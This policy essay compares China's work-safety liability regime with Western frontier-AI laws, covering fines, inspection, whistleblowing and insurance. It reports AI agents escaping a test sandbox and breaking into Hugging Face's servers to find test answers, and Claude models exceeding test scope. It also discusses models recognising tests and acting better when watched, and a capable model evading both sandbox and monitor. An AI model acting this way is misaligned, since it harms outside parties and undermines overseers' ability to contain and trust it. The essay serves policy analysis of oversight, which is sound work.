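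The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down. The summary includes no duty for companies to assess themselves, but they would have to anyway to know whether their next model was illegal. Anyone who tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

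The bill does not name a responsible officer in advance, but executives could be punished personally. They would risk prison for building the system even if it never hurt anyone, whereas China's accident fines apply only after an accident. The sponsors compare the sentence to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The definition is the bill's biggest problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The definition also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level, so a developer's guilt might depend on how easy a prosecutor thought the modification was. A Chinese prosecutor charging someone with dangerous operations has a much simpler question to answer, such as whether the manager switched off the gas alarm. Reason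 reported that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Investigators could at least look for that activity in a company's records.

### Banks already name the manager

A Western country can hold executives personally accountable even when no crime has been committed, as Britain does under its Senior Managers Regime. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards proposed the idea in 2013, after finding that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis and later scandals by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019.

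A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management role. It must also submit a statement of that person's responsibilities and a map showing how responsibilities fit together across the bank. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can take action against the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that job could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, but the government dropped that plan before it took effect.

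The British penalties are close to China's in that both countries tie fines to a manager's income. To fine an individual, the Financial Conduct Authority normally starts with 0% to 40% of what the person earned from the job during the breach, depending on how serious the breach was. It can then adjust the figure, and can ban the person from the industry. But the British percentage depends on both the manager's conduct and its consequences, whereas China sets it by the accident tier.

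One case is more relevant to AI than most banking scandals because it involved a failed computer project. TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure a key supplier was ready. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances. An executive at an AI laboratory might similarly rely on an evaluator's report without asking what the evaluator had tested.

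Approvals under the regime take time, and personal liability encourages defensive paperwork, as it does in Chinese factories. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators opened consultations on making the regime cheaper and quicker, including by requiring fewer approvals.

British proposals to apply the regime to AI have so far concerned firms that use AI. In 2022 the regulators asked whether banks should have a dedicated senior manager for AI, and most respondents thought existing roles were enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain, by the end of the year, what it expects of senior managers when a firm's AI harms consumers. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, which has not become law, would have required every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to appoint a responsible AI officer, but the officer would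 not have needed a regulator's approval. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no say over who runs the companies that build them.

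## How would each system be enforced against a frontier developer?

China's regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, and the European Commission can fine a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. California's frontier AI law mostly penalises missing or false documents. These powers are all weakest while a company is testing a model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. California has since sued OpenAI, but under general business law.

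### Inspecting a developer and stopping a launch

The CAC can stop a public launch in China by withholding a filing number. After the launch, the Interim Measures let officials inspect the service and make the company explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithms work. Under a 2018 regulation, police can also inspect internet companies on site or test their systems remotely. Work-safety inspectors can enter an AI laboratory as they can any workplace, but they would check physical safety, such as the batteries and fire exits, rather than the AI models.

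In the EU, a developer does not need approval before it releases a model. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can then require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It cannot search the company's offices, and its powers took effect only in August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did.

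SB 53 gives California's officials no power to inspect a laboratory or block a release, but they have some influence over OpenAI through a separate agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, explains that Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The committee can halt a release, so the decision is made inside the company, where China also places primary responsibility. No other developer has to follow that agreement.

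### What the fines are worth

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. The table applies each law's maximum fine to a company with that revenue, at 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Law | Maximum fine on the company | In dollars | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, human-like AI measures | 200,000 yuan | 29,000 | 1 minute |
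| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1 million | 40 minutes |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan | 1.4 million | 1 hour |
| China, Work Safety Law | 100 million yuan | 14 million | 10 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | 390 million | 11 days |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law | 5% of turnover | 650 million | 18 days |

Only the last two would worry a company of this size, because they grow with its revenue. OpenAI is also growing fast, so it already takes in enough revenue to cover the fixed fines in less time than the table shows. Suspension is a heavier threat than most of the fines, since OpenAI would lose about $1.1 billion if a regulator halted all its sales for a month.

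The CAC has shown that it will impose the largest of these fines and punish executives too. In July 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion at the time, for collecting too much personal data, and fined Didi's chairman and president 1 million yuan each. By then, it had already blocked Didi from signing up new users for a year. However, no Chinese regulator could impose a comparable fine for a dangerous model.

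### Who can sue

Victims in China can sue an AI developer, but under the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion they will usually have to prove that it was careless. Under China's Civil Code, manufacturers of defective products and people who handle explosives can owe damages even if they took every care. The court could have applied the same rule to powerful AI, but chose to treat it more like an ordinary service.

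A Hangzhou court had already taken this approach in a case over a chatbot that gave a user wrong information and promised compensation if the information was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company and that the company had taken reasonable precautions, so the user received no compensation.

That is a sensible result for a wrong answer about a university. It is harder to defend after a grave accident, because the evidence of carelessness would be in the developer's own records, and the public never sees the self-assessments that companies file with the CAC. The court's exemption for open-source developers limits liability further. If criminals used a free Chinese model in a cyberattack, the victims could probably sue only the criminals. But the exemption also lets small developers publish their work without fearing a ruinous claim over what a stranger does with it.

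Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, and the law creates no new liability for harm, according to a release from the California State Senate. People who are harmed must rely on older laws. The EU AI Act gives victims no right to damages either, but by 9 December 2026 member states must apply a revised directive on product liability, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Under it, an injured person will not have to prove carelessness. The directive protects only individuals, so a company whose servers were attacked could not use it.

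### The Hugging Face intrusion, law by law

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the July intrusion. OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. No human had told them to. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services.

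One OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages where others could read them. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to connect the two events the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

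The table shows how each law would treat these events, with the Chinese rows assuming that they had happened at a laboratory in Hangzhou.

| Law | Does it cover the intrusion? | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Work Safety Law | Doubtful; probably the lowest tier if so | 1 hour | 1 million yuan, or 5 million with the multiplier; 40% of a year's income for the head |
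| China, generative AI measures | No | None | None |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Probably | 4 hours, if serious enough | Probably 500,000 yuan; 100,000 for each person directly responsible |
| California, SB 53 | No, according to the state | 15 days for incidents it covers | None for the intrusion itself |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Arguably, for a model already on sale | 5 days | 3% of turnover, but only since August 2026 |

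This incident fits the definition of a work-safety accident better than a stranger misusing a chatbot does, because the developer's software did the damage during the developer's own work. But nobody was hurt, so to classify it as one, a regulator would have to count the cost of repairing another company's servers as direct economic loss.

If the regulator did so, the head of the company would be fined only if they had neglected one of the seven duties. The May warning would then matter a lot, because hazard inspection is supposed to prevent cases where staff see a hazard and leaders don't understand it. The fine would still be small for some executives. OpenAI's tax filing put chief executive Sam Altman's 2023 pay at about $76,000, and 40% of that is about $30,000.

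OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. A strict inspector might compare this to a factory switching off its gas alarm, for which officials in China multiply the fine. But OpenAI did it to learn what the models could do at full strength, and it left on the monitoring that raised the alert on 19 July.

The CAC's generative AI measures would not apply, because the test was not a service to the public. The Cybersecurity Law would apply, because the agents also took over part of OpenAI's research network, and a network's operator has a duty to protect it. The law also bans intruding into other people's networks, but the ban seems to be written for intrusions that a person intended. Under CAC measures in force since November 2025 (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法), most companies must report an incident within four hours if it is at least "relatively serious", for instance because it exposed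 a million people's data or cost 5 million yuan. An intrusion that took limited private data might not qualify, so a Hangzhou laboratory perhaps would not have had to report it.

### Why California's AI law missed it

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) lists death or injury resulting from stolen or altered weights or from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The intrusion killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not think the intrusion met the reporting threshold.

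The state's reading is questionable because SB 53 also covers some deception by a model, even if nobody is hurt. The law exempts tests designed to provoke the deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking instead. A company could still easily convince itself that it need not report because the deception had not materially raised catastrophic risk.

The State Senate's release had described major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model as reportable, without mentioning that somebody had to be hurt. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered the case. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours any event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of its controls. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the original was the better choice.

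Even if the incident had been reportable, the required report would have been short. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a report needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI published far more than that in August. The lack of a report in May was the greater loss. If the law had required a report of the first escapes to the internet within 15 days, the state would have known about them about a month before the agents reached Hugging Face.

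Europe's rules come closer to covering the incident. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the market, and the model mainly responsible had not been released. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could argue that the version under test, which had fewer safeguards, was not the product on sale.

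### California sues anyway

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges the Hugging Face intrusion was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the company deceived the public about its safeguards. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments.

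The Unfair Competition Law sets a penalty of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a judge counts as one violation. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, and that OpenAI privately admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The total would be about $200,000 if the judge counted each loss of control, $1.75 million if the judge counted each agent that attacked Hugging Face, and $44 million, which OpenAI earns in about 30 hours, if the judge counted each action.

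Bonta also wants a court order that would make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The order could matter more than the penalties, because a judge could control how the company tests its models, which no official can do under SB 53. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

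The case also shows how much the state depends on what a company chooses to hand over. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) covered the subpoenas that came before the suit. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered them with a little public information, its blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A Chinese work-safety inspector could enter the company, read its records and question its staff without waiting for a reply, and obstructing the inspector could multiply the fine.

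Bonta's suit names two OpenAI organisations and 100 defendants it has not yet identified, but not Altman. Florida's suit of June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users names both Altman and the company and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses both of putting speed and profit above safety and ignoring experts' warnings. Florida will have to show what Altman personally did wrong, whereas in China the head's duties are written down in advance, so a prosecutor or regulator can check whether each was met.

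### Firing the people who object

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details.

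Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also fear that how OpenAI has talked about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared.

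SB 53 might not protect them even if their account is entirely correct. The law covers employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, which may well include the three, but it protects only disclosures to certain people. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not METR. Winshell (2025) had warned in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

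Whistleblowers would have a strong position if a court found that the law covered them. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that they can sue on their own behalf and recover their legal costs. Most of the burden of proof would also fall on the company.

Article 26 of China's Work Safety Law has a broader ban on dismissal, but the law sets no specific penalty for breaking it. Article 26 protects safety managers who do their job, whomever they talk to, so it would fit Korbak's case well if he had held that post and his account is true. But an AI company's safety managers are the people who check its wiring and evacuation plans, so researchers who study models would not be covered. None of the CAC's main AI measures protects the algorithm security responsible person from dismissal.

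European staff have had better protection since August 2026, when the EU's whistleblower directive began to apply to breaches of the AI Act. They can report to the authorities without going to their employer first, and an employer who then punishes them must prove that it had another reason. Like California, though, Europe would treat a report to a private evaluator less favourably than one to an official.

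### Campaigns in China, light penalties in the West

The CAC enforces its AI rules largely through campaigns, in which officials across the country pursue one kind of violation for a few months. In 2025 it ran a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted unregistered services, including apps that "undress" people in photographs, as well as tools that clone faces or voices without consent, tutorials for making such tools, poorly vetted training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Officials dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in that phase, and with over 14,000 in the first phase of the 2026 campaign.

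Few of those 14,000 can have been frontier models, since perhaps a dozen Chinese companies train anything close to one. Most must have been small apps and services, which officials can find by searching an app store. That kind of search would not reveal a laboratory's failed safety test.

Criminal cases have followed the same priorities. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months. They were convicted of producing obscene material for profit because of what the chatbot wrote to users, and they appealed. So a Chinese court has sentenced individuals to prison over what an AI system produced, though for obscenity rather than a dangerous loss of control.

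Campaigns are defensible because the CAC can't watch every app all year, and a campaign lets it respond within weeks to abuses that the drafters of the rules didn't foresee. Leniency between campaigns also gives companies room to experiment, which the government openly wants. But companies learn to behave only when officials are looking. Selective enforcement also favours firms with friends in government, as it did in the mines, and a leading AI company that the state regards as a national asset is likely to have many.

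Western governments have brought few cases under their frontier AI laws. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken California's SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law was written to punish this kind of breach, but no penalty under it has become public. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, but used the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

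Light penalties are easier to defend when regulators are still learning what can go wrong. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft of SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A developer that risks only $1 million has less reason to hide an incident than a factory head who could lose a year's income, and the Chinese mines showed how much concealment heavy punishment can encourage. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it, though no frontier AI law required it to. Authorities can also use general laws in serious cases. A coalition of attorneys general from other states has told OpenAI that the intrusion may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

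Industry lobbying is a less principled reason for some of the lightness. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 and dropped its liability provisions after the industry lobbied them. The argument from candour is also weaker than it looks, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion and OpenAI could hardly have expected its part to stay secret. If Bonta's complaint is accurate, OpenAI was much less forthcoming about the other 80 or so losses of control, which had no victim ready to publish an account.

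*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted tougher rules than the ones it had opposed a year earlier.

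## Which frontier AI risks would a work-safety model miss?

A work-safety model would mainly miss the rare, very large harms that prompted frontier AI laws. It would deal better with ordinary failures inside AI companies, such as a test environment that someone forgot to disconnect from the internet. Its accident penalties stop rising at 30 deaths, its inspectors look for faults they already know how to recognise, and its duties fall on an operator, which a published AI model may not have. China's stricter rules for mines and dangerous goods narrow some of these gaps.

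### No accident record to learn from

Chinese officials can learn from workplace accidents because there are so many. Restaurant explosions, for example, led them to require gas alarms. No AI model is known to have caused mass deaths, so an AI regulator has no comparable record to learn from.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose catastrophes happen at random, at a steady average of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is

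e^(−*rT*)

The highest yearly rate of catastrophes that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none in *T* years is about 3/*T*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After five years without a catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year at 95% confidence, or one every 20 months. Hardly anyone believes it is that high, but a five-year record can't rule it out. Showing by this method that the rate is below one in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

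Counting company-years instead of years doesn't lower the upper limit on the accident rate for the industry as a whole. Twelve developers with five accident-free years each make 60 company-years, which lowers the limit to 0.05 accidents a year per company, but that is still 0.6 a year across all twelve. By comparison, China's nine accidents in the top two tiers in 2025 are consistent with an underlying rate of 4 to 17 a year.

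The rule also assumes that next year will be as dangerous as last year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. An old model's safety record is poor evidence of how safe a much more capable model will be.

Engineers can estimate some rare risks without waiting for accidents. Few nuclear reactors have melted down, so engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of the parts. If a sandbox (an isolated test environment) fails once in 100 tests and a monitor misses one escape in 100, an unnoticed escape should happen once in 10,000 tests, provided the two failures are independent. With AI they may not be independent, because a model capable enough to escape the sandbox may also be good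 at avoiding the monitor. The true rate could then be close to one in 100.

Near misses are better evidence, and several occurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. The true rate for that set-up is probably between 11% and 35%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were off, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower.

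A regulator could use counts of small failures to see which kinds are becoming more common, but not to learn how often a small failure grows into a catastrophe, which is the figure it would most want.

### Losses that nobody can pay

The economist Steven Shavell described the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. People who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it, because they lose the same amount whether the harm equals their total wealth or a thousand times that.

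The 100-million-yuan cap in China's Work Safety Law creates a similar problem even for companies that could pay more. Take a disaster that costs $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53, or about 7 billion yuan. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 million yuan a year and cuts the yearly chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.5%:

benefit to society: 0.005 × 7 billion = 35 million yuan a year  
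benefit to a company that risks only the maximum fine: 0.005 × 100 million = 500,000 yuan a year

The measure is worth three and a half times what it costs, but the fine gives the company no reason to pay for it. The accident tiers add to the problem because the top one starts at 30 deaths. A company would face the same maximum fine for 30 deaths as for 30 million, and its head would lose only one year's income in either case.

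Besides facing a fine, a developer would lose customers, and victims could sue. China's top court requires victims to prove fault, but Yablonskaya (2026) notes in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the official commentary expects more care from developers and providers as their systems become more autonomous. A company with OpenAI's revenue could pay a billion-dollar judgment, so ordinary lawsuits might deter it from causing a loss of that size. Legislators could also replace the cap on fines with a share of turnover, as China's personal data law does.

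In the worst cases, though, no company could pay enough. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would cost about $13 trillion in lives alone. Prison has a similar limit, since a chief executive can serve at most one lifetime.

The nuclear industry's partial answer is to share liability. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, each reactor owner insures its own site, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The whole pool comes to roughly $16 billion. If frontier developers shared liability, each would have a financial interest in its rivals' safety. But somebody would have to decide how much each company should contribute, and insurers setting premiums would be limited by the rule of three, under which n trials without an accident show, with 95%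 confidence, only that the accident rate is below about 3/n.

### Approval before anything goes wrong

Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation in advance works better than liability where those who cause harm could not pay for it. China already regulates mines and dangerous-goods projects in advance, requiring officials to approve their designs before construction. Approval doesn't depend on a long accident record or on a manager's fear of fines, so it could in principle work where both are lacking.

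Approving projects in advance depends on officials knowing what a safe design looks like. Engineers know the pressure at which a steel tank fails, but nobody can yet tell from a training plan whether the model will help someone make a virus. An official might therefore refuse harmless projects or approve dangerous ones. Testing the finished model would provide better evidence, but by then someone could steal it.

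Quantity thresholds are easier to apply. When a Chinese site holds several dangerous chemicals, the national standard adds up how close each is to its own threshold:

*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + ...

Here *q* is the amount of each chemical on site and *Q* is its threshold. If the ratios *q*/*Q* add up to 1 or more, the site is a major danger source. The threshold is 5 tonnes for chlorine and 10 for ammonia, so a plant with 3 tonnes of chlorine and 5 of ammonia scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and must register, even though it is below both thresholds.

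Officials can likewise use computing thresholds to identify particular companies without estimating how likely a disaster is. But chemists know roughly how far a chlorine cloud spreads and what concentration kills, while legislators chose 10^26 operations largely to catch the biggest models. The chemical formula also counts everything on the site, whereas AI thresholds count only the computing used to develop one model. Ten thousand copies of that model working as agents could arguably do more damage than one.

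The CAC's rules do not use computing thresholds. The nearest equivalent is in the measures on human-like chatbots, which require a new assessment when a service reaches a million registered users. That threshold would miss a dangerous model that has not been released, because it has no users.

### Inspecting something nobody fully understands

A work-safety procedure could do little to assess loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes and that people cannot stop. Many Chinese companies score a risk by multiplying its likelihood, exposure and consequence. On the water ministry's scale, a model that runs all day has an exposure of 10, and an accident that kills 30 people or more has a consequence of 100. The score for a loss of control that deadly would then depend only on the manager's estimate of its likelihood. A manager who thinks it practically impossible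 enters 0.2 and gets 200, while one who fully expects it enters 10 and gets 10,000.

The first manager's score makes the risk orange. A building-site slope that might bury a few workers gets the same grade and a higher score, 270. The scale treats 30 deaths and 30 million deaths alike. Unlike the first manager, the manager of the building site can look up how often such slopes collapse.

Expert reviewers have similar trouble. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called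 the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Such a judgment has to be repeated as models become more capable, just as an inspector who passed a chemical plant because its tanks were nearly empty would have to return when they were full.

Ajeya Cotra explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. According to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests of whether AI could automate research had also reached their ceiling, so they could no longer measure further gains. Anthropic concedes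 in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that does so may behave better in a test than at work.

Company self-assessments can also be too optimistic. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement without seeing what it was based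 on.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close socially to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Chinese work-safety inspectors have powers that a company cannot revoke. But the coal mines showed that legal powers do not make officials independent, and no emergency bureau has METR's expertise. The EU's AI Office probably comes closest to combining such powers with expertise, since it can bring in outside experts.

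Inspectors could still do useful work without understanding a model, by checking the setup around it. In all four incidents that Anthropic found, its evaluation partner had built the test. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Someone with a checklist could have caught the error before the test began. Under the Work Safety Law, hiring a specialist firm would not have relieved Anthropic of responsibility.

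In another example, rud.is reports that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. Dual prevention is supposed to find broken safeguards like these.

A checklist could also give false comfort. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress such incidents were best explained by the misconfiguration, not by misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. An investigator who closed the case after finding the open connection would miss any cause in the model itself.

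### Before release and after publication

Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use. That judgement does not cover criminal misuse, but it implies that much of the loss-of-control risk falls outside China's Interim Measures, which exempt AI that companies do not offer to the public. Work-safety law does not share this fault, because its duties begin before production. An AI rule based on it would have covered the first test of an unreleased model.

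Developers sometimes invite outsiders to examine their internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the raw text of those models' reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored AI. Participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

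The work-safety approach is much less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights. The law gives duties to whoever runs a site, and officials can cut off the site's electricity. But thousands of people may run copies of a published model on their own computers, and the developer cannot correct or recall those copies. China's hazardous-chemicals law relies on permits for businesses that handle dangerous substances, but people can copy a model's weights without a permit.

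Chinese policymakers have begun to acknowledge the risks of open models. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework warned that they would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. Sheehan and Singer found the remedy unsatisfying because it only called for better assessment of how security flaws spread from base models to the products built on them. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng explained that version 3.0 calls for stronger safety management of open-source systems and supply chains. China has also introduced new export controls on AI, but they will not end the release of open weights, according to an October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

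The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers promote open models partly because security teams can inspect them, modify them and use them for defence. This is a serious argument, because outside researchers can examine a published model far more thoroughly than one that only its developer can open. But publishing a model also makes it much harder to act on what an inspection finds.

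The best time to check an open model is before its weights are published. Testers would have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. A staged release, in which a limited group uses the model first, would give people time to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights.

### Does blame encourage silence?

Heavy penalties have given Chinese officials and mine owners a reason to hide deaths, and AI incidents would often be easier to hide because the only evidence may be a log on the company's own servers. One of the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed happened in January 2026, but the company discovered it only in August, when staff preparing records for METR found transcripts that an earlier search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A manager who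 could have lost a year's income over the findings would have had less reason to order that search.

Reducing the cost of reporting an incident can encourage disclosure more than raising the fine for hiding it. Suppose that reporting would cost a company $500,000 in legal fees and lost business, while hiding the incident risks a $1 million fine, the maximum under SB 53. The company expects to save money by reporting only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 50%. Doubling the fine lowers that threshold to 25%. Cutting the cost of reporting to $100,000 lowers it to 10%, even with the original fine.

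Personal liability further discourages reporting if the head of the company decides whether to report and would be exposed by the report.

American aviation limits the penalties for people who report safety problems. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

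A near-miss reporting system for AI would be harder to keep confidential than the one for pilots. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a report that a model had broken into another company's servers would almost identify who filed it. Regulators would also have to define a near miss carefully, or companies would report serious failures as honest mistakes to gain the system's protection.

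The Work Safety Law spreads responsibility well beyond the head of the company, which weakens the objection to blaming one person. This also helps investigators look past the last person to touch the controls. But if ten people could be fined over one incident, all ten have a reason to keep quiet about it. Competition authorities already offer lighter treatment to the first cartel member who reports. A similar promise here would give each person a reason to report before the others do.

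### What Chinese bodies say about the gravest risks

Chinese institutions discuss loss of control and biological misuse more openly than their binding rules would suggest. On 10 September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged both risks. In an essay published that weekend, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one was a threat to the security of China's political regime. Chen also wanted China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

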